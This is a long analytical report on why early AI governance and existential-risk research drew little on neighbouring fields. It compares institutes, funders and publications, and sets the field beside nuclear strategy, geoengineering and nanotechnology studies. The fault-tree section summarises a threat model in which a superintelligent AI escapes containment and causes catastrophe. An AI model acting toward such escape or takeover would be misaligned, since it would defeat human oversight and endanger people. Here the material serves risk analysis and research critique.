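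According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), Ahmed had done fieldwork in Beijing on how Chinese technology companies and the government cooperate on the country's social credit system. She and her colleagues had a separate project on how alignment researchers do their daily work.

In the *First Monday* article, the ethnographers examined four kinds of activity: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a prize competition pays for answers to a question the sponsor has chosen and can also help the sponsor find people to hire.

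Ahmed and her colleagues opened with an imaginary computer science student who wants to work on the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group that reads books like *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI and humanity's future, and chooses a career in response. While working at a technology company, the student keeps up with safety research through papers posted on the same forums. The researchers said that real people take a path much like this one. Nobody in the story tells the student to avoid law or safety engineering, but the student always has something else to read, and everyone the student meets has read it too.

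People who have all read the same things need outsiders to catch their mistakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot in which none of the ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. But one person coded all the papers, and with so few in the sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

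Ahmed and her colleagues' account makes several explanations for insularity more plausible but does not show which is correct. A student might read narrowly because of the network, the forums or the sense of urgency that forecasts created, and this community had all three. To separate these causes, an ethnographer would need to find people exposed to one without the others.

The study also has no comparison group. Ahmed and her colleagues mentioned AI ethics but chose not to study parallel communities so they could describe this one in depth. AI ethics researchers may also meet at a few conferences, recommend the same books and hire people they know. If so, these habits can't explain why researchers in one field read more widely than those in the other.

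Timing also makes it harder to apply the findings to early AI governance research. Ahmed and her colleagues emphasized how quickly the community had grown in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, put large sums into it. The fund dissolved when his company went bankrupt later that year. GovAI was tiny in its early years and had no comparable set of prizes and student groups around it. Most of the four activities also concern technical safety at least as much as governance.

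The article appeared in a special issue called "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power". Hendrix (2024) reported in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argued that a small group of industrialists seemed to limit what could be said in mainstream computer science publications. Editors with that view would probably welcome an unflattering description of AI safety. The description may still be accurate, but readers have a reason to look for what it leaves out.

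The community hardly responded, at least on its main forum, LessWrong. Someone who was not an author posted the abstract and introduction there, and the post drew three comments. In one, a reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't tell what the main point was. In another, the poster explained that someone else had written the paper. The third was about formatting. Nobody discussed whether the description was accurate. This looks like a small example of the insularity that Ahmed and her colleagues wrote about, but most forum posts get little attention, and the complaint about clarity may have been fair.

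A researcher could test the urgency explanation directly by comparing the forecasts of people in this community with their reference lists. They often publish the date by which they expect advanced AI, and some revise it over the years. If urgency narrows reading, an author whose forecast moves from 2060 to 2035 should then cite fewer works from neighboring fields. The papers compared would have to be on similar topics, because people who expect advanced AI sooner may also switch to newer questions, to which work in law and arms control is less relevant.

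## Comparing organizations within the field, before and after 2021

Comparing the early organizations can help separate causes that Ahmed and her colleagues found occurring together. The organizations had different funders, hired from different disciplines and published in different places, so some proposed causes were present at some and absent at others.

If two organizations had the same main funder, but researchers at one used neighboring fields much more than researchers at the other, then the funder's money isn't enough by itself to make researchers read narrowly. And if researchers at a third organization read narrowly without that money, then the money isn't necessary for narrow reading either.

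Five organizations differ enough to make a comparison useful: FHI before 2016, GovAI, CSER, CSET and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American nonprofit that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011. Reputation is a poor guide to how widely their researchers read, so this section looks at what one early publication from each borrowed from neighboring fields.

### One publication from each

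The 2013 race model is a fair choice for FHI because it was among the institute's first works on governing AI. In the model, if hostile teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and the maximum capability is twice what a team gives up for complete safety, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging groups to merge. They also suggested building trust between nations and agreeing to take more precautions than competition would allow, but cited no arms control research on either subject.

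For GovAI, a typical example is Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 article on the balance between attack and defense, which security scholars use to explain when war is likely. According to GovAI's summary, the main finding is that when both sides invest more in a conflict, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. A few more troops on each side help an attacker exploit an unguarded stretch of border, but with enough troops the defender can guard all of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in cyberattacks that exploit software flaws.

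CSER's researchers often wrote for journals about science itself. Currie argued in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that the risks from new technologies are unusually hard to study, and that progress on them takes a kind of creativity that modern science doesn't reward. The article appeared in a journal of the history and philosophy of science, a field close to science and technology studies.

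For example, GCRI's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses methods from risk analysis to diagram how a superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe. CSET's 2019 report "Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States" is about how to get foreign graduates to stay.

| Organization | Staff training | Main funder | Usual venue | Stated urgency | Older fields used in the publication |
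|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI before 2016 | Philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience | Oxford Martin School | Journals, books, its own reports | No deadline | None |
| GovAI | Political science, law and others | Open Philanthropy | Its own reports, then conferences and journals | AI governance as the top global issue of "the coming decades" | Security studies, throughout |
| CSER | Philosophy of science, biology, international relations | Several, including Tallinn and the Templeton World Charity Foundation | Journals | No deadline | Philosophy of science, throughout |
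| GCRI | Engineering and public policy, geography | Small grants | Journals | High stakes, but no deadline | Risk analysis, throughout |
| CSET | Security policy, law, data analysis | Open Philanthropy | Its own reports | Present competition for skilled workers | Immigration policy and workforce research |

Researchers at four of the five organizations drew seriously on older disciplines, but each group relied mainly on one, usually one that a staff member had trained in. None of the five publications draws on research into why complex machines fail, though GCRI's uses engineers' diagrams.

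### The same funder: CSET and FHI

From 2019 to 2021, Open Philanthropy was the main funder of both CSET and FHI, which then included GovAI. Two people who helped write CSET's first reports on the AI workforce also had ties to FHI. Zwetsloot held posts at both GovAI and CSET, and Roxanne Heston had been part of FHI's governance program when it launched in 2017. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, had published a 2007 paper in *Risk Analysis* on reducing the risk of human extinction. Yet CSET worked mostly on practical questions of national policy, using research that had little to do with existential risk.

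FHI and CSET shared a donor, Open Philanthropy, and knew the same people, so neither funding alone nor personal connections can explain the difference between them. But Open Philanthropy gave FHI broad freedom, while it helped create CSET to advise Washington. These different expectations may have caused the difference.

It also isn't clear that CSET's researchers read the literature that FHI's researchers had neglected. A report about foreign graduates needs visa rules and labor statistics rather than Perrow's work on accidents. A CSET report on AI accidents would allow a fairer comparison with FHI.

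Comparing FHI with itself works better. According to Sandberg, 60 percent of the institute's core funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which supports interdisciplinary research at the university. The reinsurance company Amlin and private donors each gave 20 percent. These figures seem to leave out project grants, such as the European Union's grant for work on human enhancement. Amlin's money paid for research into whether insurers could all fail together because they rely on the same imperfect models of catastrophe. This work began in 2013, the same year as the race model, so FHI's researchers were talking to professional risk analysts at the time.

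FHI also produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, though some served mainly to satisfy the terms of grants. Its researchers read narrowly on AI even though the institute had mixed funding and a good record of passing peer review. Narrow reading therefore did not require a dominant donor or a habit of avoiding journals.

FHI drew on a wider range of disciplines after Open Philanthropy's large grants. In 2018 it began supporting doctoral students at Oxford, including some in law, engineering, medicine and zoology. But these students were junior, and much of the 2018 grant went unspent because the philosophy faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later froze hiring. The grant therefore changed FHI less than its size suggests.

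### The same worry: GCRI and FHI

Barrett and Baum's paper is about the same danger as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but they approached it as risk analysts. They used a fault tree, which engineers developed to find out how systems such as nuclear reactors can fail. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works backward to its causes, joining them with "gates". An AND gate means that every cause must be present for the accident to happen, while an OR gate means that any one is enough.

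In Barrett and Baum's tree, a catastrophe requires six things. A superintelligence that grows by improving itself must be possible, somebody must build the first version, and containment must fail. Its designers must also fail to give it safe goals, it must not develop safe goals on its own, and nothing must deter it from doing harm. Preventing any one of the six would therefore prevent this kind of catastrophe.

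The method also revealed a gap in existing arguments that is much easier to miss in prose. Barrett and Baum listed four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself, such as making its goals stable or leaving it open to correction. They couldn't tell from the literature whether any one measure would be enough or all four were needed, so they labeled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure fails one time in ten, independently of the others. If any one is enough, goal safety fails only when all four do, which happens one time in 10,000. If all four are needed, goal safety fails when any of them does, which happens about 34 percent of the time.

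About 13 of the 46 references in Barrett and Baum's paper are to work on risk and decision analysis, nuclear war, law, or the oversight of dangerous biology. They expected readers to object that superintelligence was too new for established methods, and replied that it still involves people, technology and a chain of events, like other technological disasters.

GCRI had much in common with FHI and MIRI. The Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work and also gave FHI researchers $1.8 million in 2015. Barrett and Baum thanked 13 named people for comments or discussion, including Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Sandberg, and Armstrong and Shulman, who both worked on the race model. Barrett and Baum most likely added the references to books about reactor safety themselves, because the paper's journal specialized in AI and its two anonymous referees had no particular reason to ask for them. Barrett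 had a doctorate in engineering and public policy, and in 2013 he and Baum had co-written an analysis of accidental nuclear war for *Science & Global Security*, a journal that covers arms control.

This is good evidence that training matters, and that researchers who share a community's concerns and friends can still read outside it. But Barrett and Baum borrowed a method more than a body of knowledge. They took most of the tree's contents from the literature on superintelligence, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, and Sotala and Yampolskiy. They didn't use records of real accidents to study how often containment fails or how designers come to overlook hazards.

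### The limits of five cases

Four proposed causes, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and five organizations can show at most five of those combinations. Two causes may also matter only in combination. For example, concentrated funding might have little effect at a school of foreign service but a large effect at an institute where everyone already shares the donor's outlook.

The organizations weren't independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped run FHI before he ran CSER. Peter Cihon and Maas, both of GovAI, wrote a paper with CSER's Luke Kemp about whether the world needs a single body to govern AI. Baum led a 2019 paper on the long-term future of civilization whose 14 authors included Sandberg, Armstrong, Hanson, Sotala and Maas. When an idea from risk analysis appears at two of these institutes, one person may have brought it to both.

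Another weakness is that the comparison uses only one publication from each organization, and a different choice would make FHI look quite different. In 2010 Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand published an article in the *Journal of Risk Research* about estimates of very unlikely disasters. Suppose a safety study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one study in a thousand contains a serious error, and in those cases the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure. The three researchers applied this argument to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the planet.

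FHI researchers could evidently write for risk specialists when they worked on particle physics. Three years later, other FHI researchers writing about AI cited no risk specialists. The difference may be due to the researchers or to the subject. Either way, FHI is too broad a category for a precise comparison.

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" appeared in a special issue of *Futures*, a refereed journal. The issue grew out of a CSER conference, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduced it in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*. CSER's own researchers edited the issue, so the article is weaker evidence that *Futures* was open to the field than it would be if outsiders had chosen it.

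### What the institutes thought had gone wrong

In FHI's own list of failures, Sandberg says the institute put too little effort into its relationship with the rest of the university, misjudged how colleagues elsewhere would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. The list doesn't include neglecting other people's research, and he counts curiosity about other disciplines as one of the institute's strengths. Members went to demography workshops, insurance conferences and meetings on geopolitics, and gave technical support to the pharmacology department.

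Sandberg also recalls that many job applicants seemed "too focused on narrow topics" and uninterested in connecting their research with anyone else's. To people at FHI, the specialists looked insular. The institute valued range and good ideas over credentials, and in 2018 it set up a program to train young researchers in this style. Someone hired for range may talk to people in many disciplines without knowing any one field's literature well enough to notice what a paper has left out.

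FHI's contracts may have further limited its engagement with neighboring fields. Most lasted two or three years, and only about 30 percent of the people hired received an extension. This let the institute take a chance on unusual people, but it would also have made it hard to build expertise in a neighboring field. Sandberg's account doesn't mention the problem, but he wrote it as a farewell and calls it neither unbiased nor complete. The omission reflects how one long-serving member remembers FHI and doesn't establish whether the problem existed.

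People at CSER were more openly worried. In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022) asked, among other things, what approaches exist for studying extreme risks, how the field could work as a coherent science, and how diverse it was. They gave no definitive answers, and listed disciplinary direction and epistemic modesty (roughly, caution about one's own conclusions) among the matters still in dispute. They also argued that the growing urgency of the risks made it more important to stop and reflect, which is the opposite of what the urgency explanation predicts.

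Criticism came from both institutes. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer, then at FHI, and Kemp, then at CSER, called for more disciplines and values in the field. The two institutes held a joint workshop on pluralism in May 2023, and a group of participants later wrote in their *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* that the field had not yet achieved it. These critics had seen the field from inside, but they were writing about existential risk research in general, and some wanted a wider range of moral values at least as much as better use of safety engineering.

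*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) describes three waves of work on existential risk, following an earlier history by Beard and Torres. The first consisted of scientists alarmed by their own discoveries, especially nuclear weapons. In the second, philosophers such as Bostrom made existential risk an academic subject. The third brought in more disciplines and paid more attention to how several failures can combine. The waves overlap, and Sundaram and Mani both work at CSER, which belongs to the third. Even so, their account suggests that researchers had begun to read more widely before 2021, so that year isn't a sharp dividing line.

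### Governance papers after 2021

Two papers from 2026 show how differently people now approach some of the same problems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them from operators of offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to argue that the installation is safe enough, so the regulator doesn't need to find a flaw first.

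The paper's sources include those regulations, the ISO 26262 standard for electronic systems in cars, and research on "argument patterns", or reusable templates for a safety case. A common template is to list the known hazards and argue that the operator has each one under control. This doesn't cover hazards that nobody has listed, which is a serious problem for a new kind of AI. According to the paper, frontier AI still lacks the standards that support safety cases in other industries.

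*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside checks on the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. Its references include Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, American procedures for certifying aircraft and recalling consumer products, NASA's guidance on safety culture, and an account of the Chernobyl accident. Its lead author, Brundage, hadn't cited Perrow in his dissertation, but one of his many co-authors may have added the reference. Several of the other sources are agency and trade-body web pages that describe how an industry manages safety but rarely test whether its methods work.

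*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies a group of such papers from 2024 and 2025, which take lessons from the regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. One paper proposes requiring AI developers to show that they are keeping certain risks below a fixed limit, as nuclear operators must. Another examines nuclear liability law, which makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident, often caps what it owes, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Insurance partly addresses Shavell's problem of the judgment-proof firm, because it can pay for harm when the firm can't and gives the insurer a reason to monitor the firm's behavior.

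GovAI itself came to engage more with neighboring fields. In 2023 two of its researchers, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, reviewed risk assessment methods from other dangerous industries. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that these industries included finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and that later researchers built on the review. Both researchers are lawyers, so they were drawing on work outside the discipline they had trained in.

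The change was uneven. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced AI, but an Oxford comparison found that such policies generally didn't refer to the wider literature on risk management. Research on these policies had also developed largely separately from research on China's approach to AI safety. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still explains in a footnote what a fault tree is, ten years after Barrett and Baum built one for superintelligence. It also says that much of the writing on catastrophic AI risk remains hard to use for practical decisions, such as which safeguard to pay for first.

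### Which causes had changed

Neither funding nor publication habits changed enough to explain the wider reading in the later papers. Funding stayed concentrated, and GovAI still relied mainly on the same donor when Koessler and Schuett wrote their review. The later papers also circulated as preprints before any journal could have asked for wider reading. Urgency grew, and Sandberg notes that successive surveys of AI experts found shorter and shorter timelines to human-level AI.

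These papers show that neither concentrated funding, nor urgency, nor publishing outside journals is enough to keep researchers from using neighboring fields. This is a fairly weak conclusion, because a cause can matter without being sufficient. For example, a short deadline might reduce a researcher's reading in those fields by a third in the same years that a new law doubles it.

The papers also can't show how much the average paper changed, because they were found by looking for work that used safety engineering. The early period had examples too, such as Barrett and Baum's fault tree and Maas's paper on normal accidents. A fair test would take a random sample of governance papers from each period and measure the share that make real use of a neighboring field.

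Three other things changed. The field grew, so it could employ several people with legal or technical training instead of relying on one. Neighboring institutions became more interested, and the United Nations' disaster-risk office and the International Science Council commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review. The research questions also became more familiar to neighboring fields. The 2013 race model was about imaginary teams, but by 2026 researchers were asking how a company should prove that its product is safe and who should check, questions that regulators of aircraft and oil platforms had been asking for decades.

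The new questions may explain much of the wider reading. Anyone who writes about safety cases will find the offshore regulations almost immediately, whatever their training or funding. To separate this effect from the others, one could check whether recent papers on the old subjects, such as races between AI developers, now cite research on arms races and patent races. If they don't, that would suggest that researchers are reading more widely mainly because their subjects have changed.

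## Comparing AI governance with other young research fields

Later papers drew on wider reading, perhaps only because the field was older. If new fields usually start out narrow and broaden as they grow, the narrowness of early AI governance research needs no special explanation, and other young fields should have been similarly narrow. Three are close enough to compare: nuclear strategy around 1960, solar geoengineering, and research on the social effects of nanotechnology. Sociologists have also tried to describe how new fields form.

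### A theory of intellectual movements

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) treat new fields and schools of thought as a kind of social movement. They define such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program that other scholars resist. They looked at both failed and successful movements and proposed four conditions that help a movement succeed.

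A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main ideas of the day. It is more likely to succeed if it has money, jobs and prestige, and if its members can regularly meet potential recruits in places such as laboratories, conferences and university departments. Its success also depends on whether members can present their ideas as relevant to the concerns of people already in the field.

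Any prediction about insularity has to be inferred from these conditions, since none of them addresses it directly. Two of them seem to make insularity easier. A movement with its own money and jobs can do without its neighbors' approval, and people who recruit through regular contact will tend to pass on the same reading. The condition about presentation discourages insularity, but only toward the audience the movement wants to win over. Early AI governance researchers wanted to persuade effective altruists and, later, people in national security. They had less need to persuade safety engineers or product liability lawyers, whose fields are roughly the ones they neglected.

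Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) criticizes the theory for offering general conditions more than mechanisms. That limitation matters here because everyone agrees that early AI governance had money and close networks, but they disagree about how these affected what people read.

Brundage and his supervisor, David Guston, applied the theory in *Understanding the movements for responsible innovation* (2019). They concluded that responsible innovation was only partly an intellectual movement, because its supporters wanted to change much more than how scholars think. Brundage writes in his dissertation that this work also described the growing attention to AI governance as an intellectual movement, though the work's abstract mentions only responsible innovation. AI governance, too, would be only partly an intellectual movement, since many of its researchers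 cared more about influencing governments and AI companies than about changing an academic discipline.

At least one leader of the early community knew the theory well. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for MIRI and asked who might put this research to practical use. Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field. He thought many scientists wrongly believed that the best new ideas drive science, because ideas also need supporters who build networks and alliances. So Muehlhauser consulted a neighboring field about how movements succeed rather than how societies govern technology.

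### Nuclear strategy, 1958 to 1961

Critics accuse AI governance researchers of ignoring arms control, among other fields, but arms control faced similar criticism when it was young. It took shape around 1960 at Harvard, MIT and RAND, a California research institute funded by the US Air Force. Its founders included Manhattan Project physicists, disarmament advocates, defense consultants and RAND strategists, according to *Benjamin Wilson*, a Max Planck Institute for the History of Science profile of a historian who studies the group.

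They had good reason to think the matter was urgent. By October 1957 the commander of America's nuclear bombers was putting up to a third of them on 15-minute alert. This made a surprise attack less likely to destroy them on the ground but made false alarms more dangerous. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, citing a press report, complained that American bombers had taken off on retaliatory missions because meteorites and birds had shown up on radar.

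The economist Thomas Schelling began studying deterrence in depth early that year, and within months he had written the paper that introduced the field's central idea, "stability". Deterrence is stable if a crisis or false alarm wouldn't push either side into striking first. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) shows that Schelling, who is usually described as a game theorist, took the idea from his training in the 1940s, when he built Keynesian models of national income.

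A simplified example shows what the two kinds of model have in common. If people spend 80 cents of each extra dollar they earn, one extra dollar of income creates another 80 cents, then 64 cents, and so on until the effect dies out. If they spent more than a dollar, income would keep growing. Similarly, suppose a false alarm raises one country's fear by 10 points, and each country responds to each increase in its rival's fear with an increase half as large. The increases are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the crisis passes. If each response is one and a half times as large, the increases are 10, 15, 22.5 and so on, until one country attacks.

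Wilson's study is strong evidence that a founder's training can shape a field. Schelling was a newcomer who knew very little about what it took to protect a nuclear force, so he used the mathematics he knew best. But his training doesn't explain why the idea of "stability" caught on. RAND's Albert Wohlstetter and other strategists had worked out their plans for protecting American weapons years earlier, and according to Wilson they adopted the idea because it helped justify those plans.

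The networks in early arms control research also look similar to those in AI governance. The Weatherhead Center's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control* describes how Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) with support from Harvard, MIT and the Ford Foundation. They tried out chapters on a joint Harvard–MIT seminar whose members included McGeorge Bundy and several others who soon took important posts under President Kennedy. Officials had the book within two weeks of the inauguration. Bundy later became president of the Ford Foundation and, in that role, gave early support to a nuclear policy center at Harvard, according to Harvard Kennedy School.

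Much of the work first appeared as RAND papers or books, but strategists also wrote for journals such as *World Politics*. Critics faulted their scholarship. Green complained in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (January 1964) that Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* was "completely devoid" of the documentation scholars normally provide. Kahn's figures for the deaths in a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million, and he didn't explain why he chose them. He was confident that the United States could cope with radioactivity, physical destruction or mass casualties separately, but admitted that he and his colleagues hadn't studied how these would interact. Princeton University Press had published the book, but as with *Superintelligence*, publication by a university press didn't guarantee careful scholarship.

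Green also criticized Schelling's experiments. In one, Schelling asked pairs of people to divide $100 into two piles without talking, and they received the money only if their divisions matched. Most chose an even split. Schelling thought that hostile countries might also settle on obvious limits, such as using no nuclear weapons in a small war, without negotiating. Green objected that the volunteers shared a culture and had nothing real to fight about. The psychologist Morton Deutsch ran similar experiments with something closer to real hostility and reached roughly the opposite conclusion.

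Deutsch's article is a good example of relevant work in a neighboring field, but it came out in 1962, two years after Schelling's book. Green's complaint is therefore a fairer criticism of the strategists who kept relying on Schelling's experiments than of Schelling himself.

The mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport attacked the strategists in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). In an unfriendly review, Schelling reduced the book to two claims, that strategic thinking is bad and that game theory is to blame. He rejected the first and called the second a reasonable but wrong guess. Wilson's research largely supports him about game theory. Critics can correctly notice that a group thinks narrowly and still blame the wrong part of its background, which is a reason to be careful about blaming philosophers for the gaps in AI governance.

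Later critics concentrated on politics. In 1967 a reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* complained that strategists trained in economics and mathematics often discussed war without its political context, and that they worked at research institutes that couldn't last long without government contracts. Chalmers Johnson, in *A Litany of Horrors*, wrote that most RAND research was deductive and seldom drew on detailed study of real societies. Both had the Vietnam War in mind, and its failures made these gaps easier to see than in 1960.

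Wilson has since made a stronger argument about money in his book *Strange Stability*. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says that the leading arms controllers had close ties to weapons contractors, always favored more research on better weapons, and dismissed disarmament as utopian and impossible to verify. The Weatherhead Center's article is more sympathetic to Schelling, who worked there. In its account, he preferred arms control because it seemed realistic during a dangerous arms race. Both accounts could be true, since people can sincerely hold a view that also suits their employer.

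This only partly supports the funding explanation. Wilson writes mainly about which policies the experts took seriously, not which books they read. Weapons contractors also profited from weapons, whereas Open Philanthropy was giving money away to reduce a danger. Matias (2026) still draws the comparison with AI in *Strange Stability*, an essay named after Wilson's book. He suspects that well-funded people who warn of an AI apocalypse may be trying to create something like the military-industrial complex, and he thinks "safety" could become as flexible a word as "stability" was. He admits that his own case for independent testing of AI is also an argument about who should get money.

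### Solar geoengineering

Scientists had long known that particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but many thought it unwise to discuss putting them there on purpose. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, called for research on the idea in the journal *Climatic Change*, arguing that it was urgent because countries were doing far too little to cut emissions. He is a clear example of what Frickel and Gross describe as a high-status founder with a complaint.

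So few researchers took up geoengineering that the journalist Eli Kintisch called them the "geoclique" in 2010. Two of the best-known members, the physicist David Keith and the climate scientist Ken Caldeira, advised Bill Gates and helped him distribute several million dollars for research from 2007. As in early AI governance, a few researchers who knew each other well had a rich donor who shared their concern.

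Solar geoengineering researchers, unlike GovAI in 2018, published mostly in refereed journals. Critics still accused them of treating a political problem as a technical one. The geographer Mike Hulme argued that nobody could govern a thermostat for the whole planet, and that better climate models would not change this. Referees were unlikely to raise this objection because they were climate scientists too.

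The British project SPICE shows what a different funder could do. Public research councils funded its researchers, who planned to test a balloon and hose by spraying water about a kilometer above the ground. Before the test could go ahead, the councils had a panel review it using ideas from responsible innovation. The panel asked for more work on public views and on where the research might lead. The test never took place, partly because of concerns about a patent application.

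The councils brought a neighboring field into the project by attaching a condition to their funding. However, they were funding an outdoor experiment that had attracted public opposition, while Gates's money went mainly to less controversial work such as modeling. A private donor facing the same opposition might have asked for a similar review.

Neighboring fields also took an interest in geoengineering fairly early. In 2009, within three years of Crutzen's article, a group at Oxford that included the anthropologist Steve Rayner and legal scholars proposed principles for governing the research. This suggests that a small founding circle needn't keep other disciplines out for long. It may have helped that people could already see what there was to govern, since volcanic eruptions had shown that particles cool the planet. Advanced AI was much more speculative in 2013.

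### Nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler, who later worked at FHI, made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s by describing tiny machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines were impossible, and most researchers worked on new materials instead. The social scientists who studied how nanotechnology might affect society are the group comparable to AI governance researchers.

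Researchers studying nanotechnology and society had public money almost from the start. *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead 2014) records Brundage's account of how scholars of science and technology, including Langdon Winner, testified before Congress and influenced the American law that led to Guston's center at Arizona State and another at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Because Congress wanted research on society, the money went to people who already knew the literature on technology and society. They published in their own academic journals, and they felt urgency because they wanted to influence the technology while it was still at an early stage.

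Social scientists who studied nanotechnology had a different blind spot, the distant future. Many saw the argument between Drexler and Smalley as a warning against studying it, so they worked on nearer problems such as nanoparticles. Brundage told Beckstead that social scientists tended to treat apocalyptic predictions as beliefs to explain rather than as dangers to prepare for. He thought they did this partly because so many past forecasts had failed and partly because they didn't know what FHI was claiming. He guessed that most people in the area either hadn't heard of FHI or grouped it with other futurists.

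This is some of the best evidence that neighboring fields weren't interested. Brundage also said that technology assessment often dealt with moderate outcomes rather than the worst ones, and that no existing framework could handle very small groups capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Someone at FHI who read this literature would have had to adapt it considerably.

But the conversation also shows that FHI looked outside its own field. Beckstead, then a researcher there, arranged the call to learn about responsible innovation, after his colleague Daniel Dewey recommended Brundage. He came away with a reading list and the names of people to contact, including Guston. Four years later, Dafoe's agenda cited none of the works on that list, so the call apparently did little to change what the group as a whole read.

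Public funding also had limits, since a law can fund a center that studies society without getting nearby scientists to read its publications. Brundage told Beckstead that scholars in this area hadn't been very successful at changing American policy, and that a later federal program on brain research gave ethics only token attention.

### What the three cases support

| Field | Founders | Early money | Usual venues | Source of urgency | What critics thought it neglected |
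|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strategy | Economists, mathematicians, physicists | US Air Force, Ford Foundation | RAND papers, books, some journals | Accidental war at any moment | Psychology, politics, disarmament |
| Solar geoengineering | Physicists, climate scientists | Private donors, some research councils | Refereed science journals | Slow cuts in emissions | Politics, public values |
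| Social research on nanotechnology | Scholars of science and technology | US government | Refereed journals | A chance to act early | Extreme long-term outcomes |
| Early AI governance | Philosophers, then political scientists | Mainly Open Philanthropy after 2016 | Its own reports, later conferences and journals | Possible advanced AI within decades | Law, safety engineering, science and technology studies |

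The founders' training is the best-supported explanation, since people in every case neglected subjects that the founders hadn't studied. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because any small group of founders will lack training in most disciplines, and critics from one of those disciplines can always say that theirs was the important one. Schelling's case is more convincing because Wilson traced a particular idea to particular techniques.

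The conditions attached to funding seem to matter more than whether the funder is private. Congress and the British research councils asked for social research and got it, while the Air Force, Gates and Open Philanthropy mostly wanted help with a problem they already had in mind. There is less evidence that publishing outside journals explains limited engagement with neighboring fields, because geoengineering researchers published in refereed journals and drew much the same criticism. Nuclear strategists worked fast under real danger, but these accounts contain no evidence that they skipped relevant reading for lack of time.

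The comparison also partly supports the idea that new fields are normally narrow. All four fields had obvious gaps in their early years, but the gaps differed, and the nanotechnology scholars drew on science and technology studies from the beginning. Being new may make a field likely to be somewhat narrow without determining which subjects it will miss.

These cases can't show how often any cause has this effect, because they were easy to choose for their resemblance to AI governance. Each involved a few experts and a frightening technology, and two also had a powerful patron. Suppose 40 young fields have each depended on one donor, and researchers in ten of them read narrowly. Someone who picked three cases from those ten would conclude that a dominant donor makes a field narrow, although this didn't happen in the other 30. Frickel similarly told Muehlhauser that case studies by design don't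 produce general knowledge. He wanted researchers to compare many movements across disciplines and over long periods, perhaps using publication data, but he hadn't yet worked out how to identify the movements systematically.

### Interdisciplinary work in AI research at large

*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) provides a baseline that doesn't depend on picking similar fields. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko analyzed 101,919 AI papers posted on arXiv between 2014 and 2024. They classified the papers' authors by the subjects of their earlier publications, and trained a program to find sentences about ethical values or social problems in each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion.

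Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49.0 percent of these sentences about society in 2014 and 71.2 percent in 2024. Their share rose even though the share of all papers by teams of computer scientists alone showed no significant trend. The share of the sentences from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 25.7 percent to 3.8 percent. Teams with social scientists also produced a shrinking share of the papers.

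Those mixed teams still wrote more about society, devoting an average of 20.9 percent of the sentences in each paper to it, compared with 7.8 percent for teams of only computer scientists. The share of such sentences across all papers had no clear trend, so the main change was in who wrote them.

If AI research in general was moving away from mixed teams, concern about extinction and money from Open Philanthropy can't fully explain why people working on AI had little contact with other disciplines. But Markus and colleagues measured only who wrote the papers and had no measure of what those people read. A computer scientist who had studied a lot of sociology would still count as a computer scientist if nearly all of their earlier papers were in computer science. Many social scientists who write about AI also publish in their own fields' journals and never post on arXiv. In addition, the researchers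 couldn't extract the abstracts of 86 percent of the papers and had to rely on the other sections.

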